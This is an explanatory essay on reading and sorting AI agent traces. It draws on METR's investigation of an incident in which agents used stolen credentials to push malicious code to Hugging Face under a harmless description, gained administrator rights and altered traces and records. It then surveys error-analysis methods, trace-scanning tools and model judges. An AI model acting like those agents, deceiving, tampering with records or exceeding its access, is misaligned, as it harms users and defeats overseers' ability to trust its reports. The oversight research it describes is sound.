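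Here t_a and t_b are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and t_k is the estimated time of step k. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, the estimated time of the tenth step would be 10:05. The estimate is wrong if one of those steps took 15 minutes.

METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. METR points out that the test over-represents stretches with many known times, and that errors elsewhere could be larger. OpenAI also retrieved twenty exact times, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. Ordinary tracing software records a start time for every span, which would have made these estimates unnecessary.

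The classification was less dependable. The model that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the scoring from attempts to tamper with records, so METR merged the two categories. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of traces.

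METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that reviewers would have noticed if it had.

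About 7% of the traces that METR examined were inaccurate in places because agents had altered them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. Regularly saving a fingerprint of the messages outside that system might have settled the question.

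### Who controls an investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It withheld, among other things, details of how it had trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

Critics objected that the team was too small, the scope was too narrow, and a model involved in the incident shouldn't have analysed it. They also questioned whether a report is independent if the company under investigation can cut text from it and decide whether to invite the same people back.

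METR's account supports much of this. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment, but it admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its claims.

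The objections seem to me to weaken some conclusions much more than others.

The right to cut text matters more for what the report omits than for what it includes, because readers have only METR's word that nothing important is missing. It can't explain findings that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the 700 agents that joined the attack. Errors by the analysis model could affect any finding that nobody checked by hand.

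METR had asked for more in July, before the inquiry began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth, and listed the access they would need. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The table compares METR's requests with what it got.

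| METR's request | In its own inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete traces, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete traces, but no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
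| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect, for a still more thorough inquiry | Outside the agreed scope |

The first gap matters most for establishing causes. METR could read the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, but it couldn't rerun the main model on the same input with, say, the other agents' messages removed to see whether it still joined. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

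## The case for having people read and sort failures

METR began its inquiry with an attack to explain, whereas most teams that maintain a product start with thousands of traces, no list of what tends to go wrong, and perhaps a quality score that nobody knows how to raise. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) advises such teams to read a sample of traces, write down what went wrong, group the notes and count them. Husain and Shankar call this error analysis and consider it the most important part of evaluating an AI product.

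The aim is to learn how a system fails on real inputs, and that doesn't require a theory of how the model reasons. The shop can discover that its agent refuses valid returns, estimate how often this happens, and delete an outdated file without knowing how the model compared 40 with 30.

Husain, a consultant, and Shankar, a computer scientist, say they have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Most of the evidence for their method comes from this experience. *AI Evals*, a collection of their answers to students' questions, reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects. It also warns that the advice consists of "sharp opinions" that won't fit every case. Because they sell a course on the subject, a comparison with teams that work differently would be stronger evidence.

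### Choosing the traces

The simplest approach is to sample traces at random. Each trace is equally likely to be selected, so the counts can later be used to estimate how common failures are across all traces, but a small sample can miss rare ones. *AI Evals* describes four targeted methods. A team can group traces by content and take some from each group, look at extremes such as the slowest runs, use a model or an existing check to flag likely failures, or start with complaints.

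All four methods can miss failures or mislead. The groups depend on how the software measures similarity, and a slow run may have nothing wrong with it. A model that flags failures tends to catch the kinds it can already recognise, and complaints leave out customers who gave up without complaining. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random traces in every batch.

A shop that hasn't launched its agent yet can invent customer requests. It first chooses a few dimensions, such as the reason for the return, the age of the order and the customer's mood, and writes about 20 combinations by hand. A model can then produce more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each into a customer's message. The team can run these messages through the agent and read its responses, but this can't show how common a failure will be among real customers.

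### Taking notes and grouping them

In the first pass, called open coding, someone who knows the domain reads each trace, writes free-form notes on anything that seems wrong and marks the trace as a pass or a fail. Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail marks to a 1-to-5 scale because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure. They also advise against writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers checking for its items can overlook other problems.

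Reviewers should describe what happened in their notes and leave the cause for later. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*, a software company's guide, gives an example from a chatbot that helps parents with their phones. A good note records that the bot said it couldn't look up printer manuals although its instructions allowed web search, rather than suggesting that the search tool is probably broken. Reviewers should also note problems that have nothing to do with the model, such as a customer not getting a tracking link for a shipped order because the agent has no way to fetch one.

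When a trace contains several failures, the reviewer can record the first and skip the rest, because early errors often cause the later ones. For the refused return, it is enough to record that the agent retrieved last year's policy. This leaves out unrelated failures later in the trace, so Husain and Shankar suggest noting all independent failures if there is time.

How long reading takes depends heavily on the length of the traces. In *Error analysis to find failure modes*, his notes from their course, Strick van Linschoten (2025) estimates about an hour for 100 traces, or 36 seconds each. That may be enough for short chats. But at METR's estimate of 50 hours per million tokens, reading 100 agent runs of 100,000 tokens each would take 500 hours. For long traces, *AI Evals* recommends hiding tool outputs until the reviewer needs them, or building a tool that extracts the relevant evidence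 and links to its place in the trace.

The second pass, axial coding, groups the notes into named failure categories. Langfuse suggests five to ten, each with a one-sentence definition that another person could apply. A name such as "missing device lookup" is more useful than "information quality" because it identifies what broke. A model can propose a first grouping, but it may put different failures together because their wording is similar. In an example from *AI Evals*, a model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although they need different repairs.

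The reviewer then counts the traces in each category and keeps reading traces until new ones neither add a category nor change an existing one. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. Langfuse's rule of thumb is to stop after 20 traces in a row without a new category.

### What changed in September 2026

In July 2025, Husain and Shankar's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* recommended that teams review at least 100 traces and mentioned models only as an aid to grouping the reviewers' notes. The number was a convention, and Strick van Linschoten recalls Husain calling it a magic number to get people started.

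The September 2026 version gives an agent a much larger role. The agent first groups the traces by content and picks a varied sample, and a person annotates at least 30 of these without help. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The recommended pool is still about 100 varied traces, but the person no longer has to read all of them in order. Husain (2026) had described a similar tool in June, in *Automating Error Analysis*, that updates the categories as a person annotates, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and chooses what to show next.

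Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, explain why people should still review the first 30 traces manually. An agent that suggests problems too early can bias the reviewer, who may then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to recognise. The same page still recommends reviewing at least 100 traces, which is hard to reconcile with the new advice that one needn't read them all. A team could follow both recommendations by reading 30 in full and checking the agent's suggestions on the other 70, but that is a weaker review than the one Husain and Shankar recommended in 2025.

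This method can miss failures that don't appear in the first 30 traces. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a random sample of 30 has about a 55% chance of missing it (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). An agent that searches for failures resembling the reviewer's notes then has no note to match it against. Asking the agent for traces unlike any seen so far helps, as does reading more random ones.

### A review of 100 returns

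Suppose the shop handled 6,000 return requests last month. The engineer draws 100 traces at random, and the head of the returns desk reads them all himself. (The review and its figures are invented.) Here are some of his notes:

| Trace | Note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refused at 40 days. We allow 60. | Fail |
| 9 | Approved, but never says where to send the parcel. | Pass, later changed to fail |
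| 17 | She wanted a bigger size and got a refund. | Fail |
| 23 | Fine. | Pass |
| 31 | Says the refund went through. The refund tool had returned an error. | Fail |
| 38 | Refused at 52 days, quotes a 30-day limit. | Fail |
| 66 | Exchanged item. Counted from the first purchase, not the exchange. | Fail |

He passed trace 9 at first because the decision was right. By trace 40 he had seen several customers write back to ask for the address, and he decided that an approval without one was a failure. He then corrected his earlier grades.

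In the end 73 traces pass and 27 fail. He sorts each failed trace by its first failure, and he and the engineer agree on what to do:

| Category | Traces | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Old return period applied | 11 | Fix: delete last year's policy and filter the search by date |
| No return address given | 8 | Fix: require the address in the standing instructions |
| Exchange handled as a refund | 4 | Automated check by a model judge |
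| Refund announced after a tool error | 3 | Automated check in code |
| Deadline counted from the wrong date | 1 | Monitor |

They start with the two failures that a simple change might remove. Husain and Shankar advise against building a check for a failure that a better instruction would prevent, as does Langfuse.

Deciding whether a customer wanted an exchange takes judgement, so a rule in code would miss many cases. A model judge could read the conversation instead, but the shop would first have to check its verdicts against human labels. Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. The shop has only four failed examples, so it would have to collect more before it could trust the judge.

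The false refund messages are rarer, but each leaves a customer waiting for money that isn't coming. Ordinary code is enough to catch them, because it can compare each message with the refund tool's result and hold the message back if they conflict. A single miscounted deadline doesn't justify a check yet, but the shop can search for other returns of exchanged items to see whether the error recurs.

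After the changes, someone has to read new traces. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. Fewer can be enough to detect a common failure. If the agent still applied the old return period in 11% of runs, there would be only about a 3% chance that 30 new random traces contained no example of the error.

### What the counts can show

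Suppose none of the 100 traces contains a refund sent to the wrong customer. If this happens in a share p of all runs, the chance that a random sample of n traces contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 traces, p is about 3%, so the shop could be refunding the wrong person up to about 180 times a month without a single case in the sample. Lowering the bound to 1% would require reading about 300 traces and finding no wrong refunds. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every case. If he spots only half, the bound for 100 traces rises to about 6%.

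The rates of the failures that do appear are also uncertain. For the old return period, 11 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, or roughly 380 to 1,100 customers a month. For the missing address, the range is about 4% to 15%. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the two failures in the table could be due to chance. The order matters little to the shop because both failures are easy to fix, but it would matter if the team had time to fix only one.

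The count for the missing address may also be too low. If a trace contained both a wrongly applied deadline and a missing address, the head of returns recorded only the deadline error. Once the shop has fixed the old return period, the address problem may look more common even though it occurs just as often.

Counts from traces that an agent picked can't be used to estimate how often a failure occurs. Suppose the agent searches the other 5,900 traces for refusals like number 4 and flags 50, and the head of returns confirms 40 of them. That 80% measures how accurate the agent's suggestions were. Adding the 50 flagged traces to the random ones would give 51 cases in 150, or 34%, three times the rate in the random sample. The 40 extra cases are still useful for working out causes and for testing an automated check.

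Langfuse's own example has this problem. Its phone-support bot had 478 recorded conversations, and 11 of them had more than one exchange. These make up about 2% of the conversations but 11 of the 100 traces in the sample, because the guide deliberately over-represents unusual cases. The guide then reports that the bot impersonated the user's real child in 58% of traces, though it calls its figures illustrative because they come from only 19 labelled traces. The figures were enough to show that the bot's persona needed work, but they are weak evidence of how often real users met the problem.

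A team that stops reading after 20 traces without a new category of failure has only weak evidence that it has found every category. If the undiscovered categories together affected 10% of traces, 20 random traces would still contain none of them about 12% of the time. A team worried about rare but expensive failures should look for them directly, for example by sending its agent difficult requests.

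### When the reader's standards change

The head of returns changed his mind about missing addresses halfway through. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed it in nine practitioners, recruited through a Twitter post, who had all built products on language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to put together automatic checks for the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. They thought aloud while using a prototype called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, wrote candidate checks and had them rate individual outputs with a thumbs up or down.

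Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two of them wanted the extracted items to be proper nouns and at first failed any output that included anything else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

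These changes support the advice to read outputs before writing a rubric, though Shankar is an author of both the study and the advice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would stop changing with more time, because participants kept adapting them to the outputs. A study of nine volunteers doing one short task can't settle that question. The proper-noun example could also mean that the participants lowered their standard to what the model could do.

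In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) worked with five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three models' answers to each request and revised their criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

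Criteria drifted here too, but the experts had already written many detailed rules, such as limits on added sugar, before they saw any answers. Afterwards they paid more attention to presentation. The dietitians wrote an average of no criteria about visual formatting before seeing the answers and 1.4 afterwards, while their criteria about follow-up questions to the patient fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, where people fit their standards too closely to the few outputs they see.

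Seeing the answers also led to useful rules. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. The models mostly based new criteria on what the answers contained and added none for what was missing. The study had no group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the changes may have come from thinking for longer.

It makes sense for the shop to start by writing down the rules it already knows, such as the 60-day rule, and to treat the list as incomplete. This mostly fits Husain and Shankar's advice, since they accept initial expectations as a starting point and object mainly to detailed rubrics.

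Some apparent drift may be inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would return. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant. Individual ratings moved much more, and the reliability between the two rounds was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same.

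Despite the paper's title, these results look more like noise around stable standards than drift in one direction. Rating a research idea is also much vaguer than deciding whether a 40-day-old order falls within 60 days. The head of returns can measure his consistency by mixing 20 traces he has already graded into a later batch and regrading them without seeing his first grades. If he has changed a definition on purpose, he should regrade every trace it affects. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants instead twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

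### Ready-made categories

A team could skip much of this work by adopting someone else's list of failures. The best-known example for agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems in which several agents work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes.

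*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups of failure modes. System design issues include breaking the rules of a task or role and failing to stop when the system should. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring another's input. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the results.

A language model applied the labels to the traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched those of experts with 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is much lower than the accuracy, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces and "no" is usually correct. These figures compare a model with people, so they don't show how well two people would agree.

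A shared list of failure categories lets researchers compare systems. *Ask Your Advisor* applies one such list, MAST, to failed runs in which a weaker model could consult a stronger one. On a test of software repairs, one agent often ignored the other's input in the failed runs where an outside rule decided when to consult. This was much less common on a second test. The shop's own categories for its returns would be useless for such a comparison.

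The list fits some systems badly, though. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private context. Three of MAST's failure modes, including the loss of conversation history, can't occur in these systems because they require a shared process. Other failures are missing from MAST, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover.

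Papers can also label failure modes inconsistently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that matches no single mode and places it closest to mode 2.4, which it calls state desynchronisation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists mode 2.4 as information withholding. Anyone matching the two papers' counts by mode number would be comparing different failures.

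For the refused return, the nearest MAST label would probably be one of those for verification. From that label, the engineer would learn that the agent should have checked something, but she would know where to look if the label were "old return period applied". The head of returns could still use MAST after finishing his own categories, to check for failures he may have overlooked. If he read it first, he would be inclined to find the failures it lists.

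### One person's categories

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final word on quality. A psychologist might fill this role for a mental health chatbot. They argue that having one decision-maker avoids long disputes about labels. They suggest using several reviewers and measuring their agreement mainly for large organisations or products that span different domains.

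Another expert might have produced different categories, and with only one reviewer, the figures can't show any disagreement. Some of it is harmless. For example, whether an approval without an address counts as a failure depends on what service the shop wants to offer, and somebody has to decide that. The notes also refer to particular traces, so a colleague can read trace 9 and dispute the reviewer's judgment. To test a definition, a team can give it to that colleague with 20 traces and check whether the labels match the reviewer's.

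Blind spots are a more serious problem, because when a reviewer misses a failure, there is no note for anyone else to dispute. The team with the patronising chatbot in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews needed an outside tester to notice the problem. The dietitians and teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study thought less about layout and plain language than the people they were supposed to help did. The head of returns knows the policy by heart, so he may not notice that a refusal is incomprehensible to someone who doesn't. Having a few customers read some of the same traces would help more than adding a second manager.

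### From a category to a cause

Experimentalists can object that sorting failures doesn't explain them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* provides some evidence for this. It applied MAST to agents that ran on three different models and compared failed runs with successful ones. "Incorrect verification" occurred in the following shares of runs:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
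| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Bad checks are clearly associated with failure, but half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained them too, so a bad check alone doesn't make a run fail. Some of the association may also come from the labelling, since anyone who knows that a run failed may look harder for a mistake.

A category can also contain failures with different causes. Suppose the engineer opens the 11 traces in which the agent applied the old return period. In eight, the search had retrieved last year's policy. In the other three, it had retrieved the current policy, but the standing instructions still mentioned 30 days. Deleting the old file could fix at most eight of the 11, and she would need the experiments with both limits to find out whether it fixed those.

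In an example from Langfuse's guide, the causes of failures remained uncertain even after sorting. A model had put two failures into one category, one where the bot didn't disclose that it wasn't the user's child and one where it actively played the child. The reviewers separated them because they thought the failures had different causes and needed different instructions. After the reviewers counted the cases, the guide attributed both failures to the same badly adjusted persona instruction. The only way to find out which explanation was right was to change that instruction and run the bot again.

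Husain and Shankar deliberately postpone the search for causes, because a team that investigated every failure as it came up might spend a week on the one miscounted deadline before discovering that 11 customers in 100 had received a wrong refusal. With their method, the engineer can see which failures deserve an experiment and already has the traces to run it on.

Having people read and sort failures works only when a reader can recognise the failure in a single trace. If an agent were biased against certain surnames, each refusal might look reasonable on its own, and only a comparison of refusal rates between groups of customers would reveal the pattern.

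## The case for having models read the traces

The head of returns read 100 of last month's 6,000 traces. Advocates of automated review would have a language model read the other 5,900. If a failure occurs in one return in a thousand, it affected about six customers last month, and a random sample of 100 traces has about a 90% chance of missing all six.

Research teams face much longer traces. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reports that a single trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the agent had delegated to other agents. At METR's estimate of 50 hours per million tokens, a person would need about 650 hours to read the whole run.

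*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example of what reading traces can reveal. The Institute had agents based on nine models attempt 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 traces, many as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, although they give little evidence of whether the agents had the skill to succeed.

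### Inspect Scout: from a question to a tested check

The Institute built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this kind of analysis, with Meridian Labs, a maker of evaluation software. The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls each automated check a scanner. A scanner can be a simple text search or a model with a question to answer. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, show how to build one that detects refusals:

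1. **Define the purpose.** Agents had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. **Organise the traces.** They removed incomplete runs and gave the data fields consistent names.
3. **Read some.** In several low-scoring runs, the agent had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those in other words.
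4. **Narrow the question.** They now asked whether refusals explained the failures, and listed the signs of direct and indirect refusal.
5. **Build the scanner.** A model sorted each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In a trial on a few traces, it sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so they clarified its instructions.
6. **Validate it.** They compared its labels with a researcher's.
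7. **Use the results.** The team could then rerun the refused tasks or compare refusal rates between models.

On 400 labelled samples, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred, and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so these figures probably don't carry over to subtler failures. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and attributes the scores to Sonnet 4 in the next, even though it advises readers to revalidate a scanner whenever they change its model. After seeing the results, the researchers widened one category to include agents that gave up on a task as unsolvable. They checked the new version against the same labelled set, so that second comparison can't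 show how well the scanner would do on new traces.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that the model explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the trace. They also suggest splitting long traces and adding an "other" category for cases that fit none of the definitions.

### Docent: search, group and compare

Transluce's tool Docent lets a team start with a broad question, such as why an agent fails. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a coding agent turns the question into a program with two kinds of steps. Query steps select traces from a database without using a model, and reading steps have a model read the selected traces.

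In the documentation's main example, a query selects 100 traces and a model summarises the mistakes in each one, using a separate call for each trace. A second query collects the summaries, and one more call sorts them into five to ten groups. The team can then have the model sort each of the largest groups again, until the failures are both common and specific enough for a developer to see what to fix. The model groups mistakes much as the head of returns did with his notes, and its groups need the same scrutiny.

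Docent can also compare two agents on the same tasks. A query finds the tasks on which one agent does worse on average. A model then compares one of that agent's failed runs with the other agent's successful runs and assesses whether avoiding the mistake in the failed run mattered to their success. This assessment matters because successful runs can contain the same mistakes, as in the MAST comparison. Transluce used this method to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line.

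Some failures that Docent finds come from the test environment rather than the agent's ability. In 2025, it revealed that the test environment for InterCode, a hacking benchmark, lacked software packages that agents were trying to use. Transluce reported that adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This experiment is better evidence that the missing packages caused failures than a model's reading of the traces would be.

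Transluce warns that comparisons are useful for proposing hypotheses, not for validating them. A model asked how two traces differ is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. Transluce advises having the model rate each trace separately, then looking at a chart of the ratings. If the shop suspected that its agent was ruder to customers with certain surnames, it could mask the names, have a model rate the tone of each refusal, and compare the groups afterwards.

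### Testing a model judge

The shop wants a model judge, a model that labels traces, to find exchange requests that its agent handled as refunds. The judge should answer one yes-or-no question: did the customer ask for an exchange and get a refund instead? A second failure category would need its own question and test, because a combined score wouldn't show which failure had occurred.

The head of returns labels a set of traces by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, because seeing a verdict makes people more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend products missing from the catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

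The engineer then divides the labelled traces into two sets. She uses the first to tune the judge, rewording the question and adding examples until the verdicts mostly match the labels. She runs the finished judge on the second set, which played no part in the tuning, and calculates two rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good traces that the judge passes.

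Accuracy alone would be misleading. About 4% of the shop's traces contain this failure, so a judge that always answered "no" would be about 96% accurate but have a TPR of zero.

### Correcting the failure rate

The share of traces that a judge flags differs from the true failure rate, because the judge misses some failures and flags some good traces. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true failure rate, then

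flagged share = TPR · θ + (1 − TNR) · (1 − θ)

The first term is the failures that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of traces and has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90. The true failure rate is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 traces, about 143 are failures. The judge flags 114 of those and 86 of the 857 good traces, for a total of 200.

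False alarms can outnumber correct detections when a failure is rare, as with METR's clue detector. If 4% of the shop's 6,000 returns contain a mishandled exchange, this judge would flag 192 of the 240 real cases but also wrongly flag 576 good traces. Raising the TNR to 0.99 would cut the false alarms to about 58.

The corrected rate is also uncertain because TPR and TNR are themselves estimates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval for it. If the shop had measured the two rates on 50 failures and 50 good traces, the 14% above would have a range of roughly 4% to 25%. With 500 good traces and the same 50 failures, it would narrow to about 10% to 18%. Good traces are easy to find, so labelling more of them is a practical way to improve the estimate.

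*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. With a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.50, the formula divides by 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the result by ten. The correction can also produce negative rates, as it did for three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue in the study of product recommendations. One of the judge's error rates there was based on only three labelled examples.

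A judge can also miss most failures while reporting a reassuringly low failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about 20% of the known types of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of traces, the true failure rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's TNR, which the study had to assume. On one set of traces the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can estimate the failure rate from that result.

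The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new traces as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, using a judge with a TPR of 0.871 and a TNR of 0.968. The labelled examples included no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that the judge did equally well on those pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

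The shop could easily break this assumption. If the engineer finds her failed examples by having a model search for traces like number 17, where a customer who wanted a bigger size got a refund, most of the examples will be failures that a model recognises easily. The measured TPR will be too high.

### Labels that follow their rules and still mislead

A check can work as designed and still give a false impression of what an agent did. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested this in October with agents that used a calculator to solve school arithmetic problems. The researchers made the calculator return a wrong result 15% of the time. Fixed rules, not model judges, then labelled whether the agent had rechecked a calculation and whether a wrong value had spread.

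In one trace, Claude Opus 4.8 entered 2 × 3 and the calculator returned 5. The model continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy. The rule-based labels correctly showed that the wrong value had not spread and that the model had not rechecked it, but they did not show that the model had overruled its calculator. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 260 of the 460 cases where the rules could determine what happened to the wrong value. Across the eight models, the share ranged from 10% to 85%.

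The label for rechecking was the least reliable. It matched a human reviewer's on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule marked a check where the reviewer saw none. The rule counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

A model judge might have noticed the switch from 5 to 6, but it would still need a well-defined question. Two more people labelled 40 random traces without seeing any other labels, and their agreement on rechecking was no better (kappa 0.29). If people can't agree on what counts as a check, there is no dependable standard to validate a judge against. The shop would do better to ask whether the agent applied a 30-day limit than whether it was careful enough.

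Technical faults can distort the labels too. gpt-oss-20b appeared to score 52% on a set of chemistry questions with all its tools working correctly. But in many of the failed runs, the server had returned the model's tool requests as plain text instead of carrying them out. The model scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly.

### What the judge can see

*Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared three evaluation tools on recorded runs of two agents that answer questions about supply chains. Of the 72 test cases, 33 contained at least one failure.

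| Tool | How it works | Failures caught, of 33 | False alarms, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals | A model reads the full trace | 30 | 4 |
| PromptFoo | A model reads the answer and some added context | 29 | 19 |
| Agenta | Fixed rules compare pieces of text | 33 | 39 |

Agenta caught every failure only because it flagged every case. The two model judges caught about the same number of failures, but the one without the trace raised nearly five times as many false alarms. The judge without the trace also caught only one of nine tool-choice errors, compared with eight for the judge with the trace, because an answer usually doesn't reveal which tools the agent skipped.

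Even the full trace may not give a judge enough information. If its instructions don't include the current 60-day policy, a judge could reasonably conclude that refusing the return was correct. Transluce therefore advises teams to ask only questions that the traces can answer.

The tools also exposed errors in the human labels. Experts initially passed nine cases, then changed them to failures after a tool flagged them. The paper's introduction describes this as spot checks missing 9 of 72 failures, or 12.5%, but 72 is the total number of test cases. There were 33 failures, so the experts missed 27% of them.

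That figure also needs qualification. In four of the nine cases, the agent had called a forecast well calibrated when the data showed a systematic bias, and the reviewer didn't know the metric well enough to notice. The other five were database queries that broke a rule about how to select data but, according to the paper, returned correct results. Whether those count as errors an expert missed depends on how much the rule matters.

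Changing labels in response to the tools could also make the tools look better. When Zhang and colleagues left out the nine cases, the share of failures that Strands Evals caught fell only from 91% to 88%. This comparison doesn't account for failures that both the experts and the tools missed, which still count as passes. To find some of those, the experts would have to recheck a random sample of the cases that neither they nor the tools had flagged.

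The judges weren't always consistent either. When the researchers ran them five times on identical traces, all five verdicts agreed an average of 92% of the time for PromptFoo and 82% for Strands Evals. The Strands Evals verdicts varied more as the number of tools in a trace grew. The choice of model also made a large difference. Within Strands Evals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict every time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, while Qwen3 32B did so in only 20% of cases when judging style. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges can guide development but aren't reliable enough to approve or block a software release automatically.

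### Known biases

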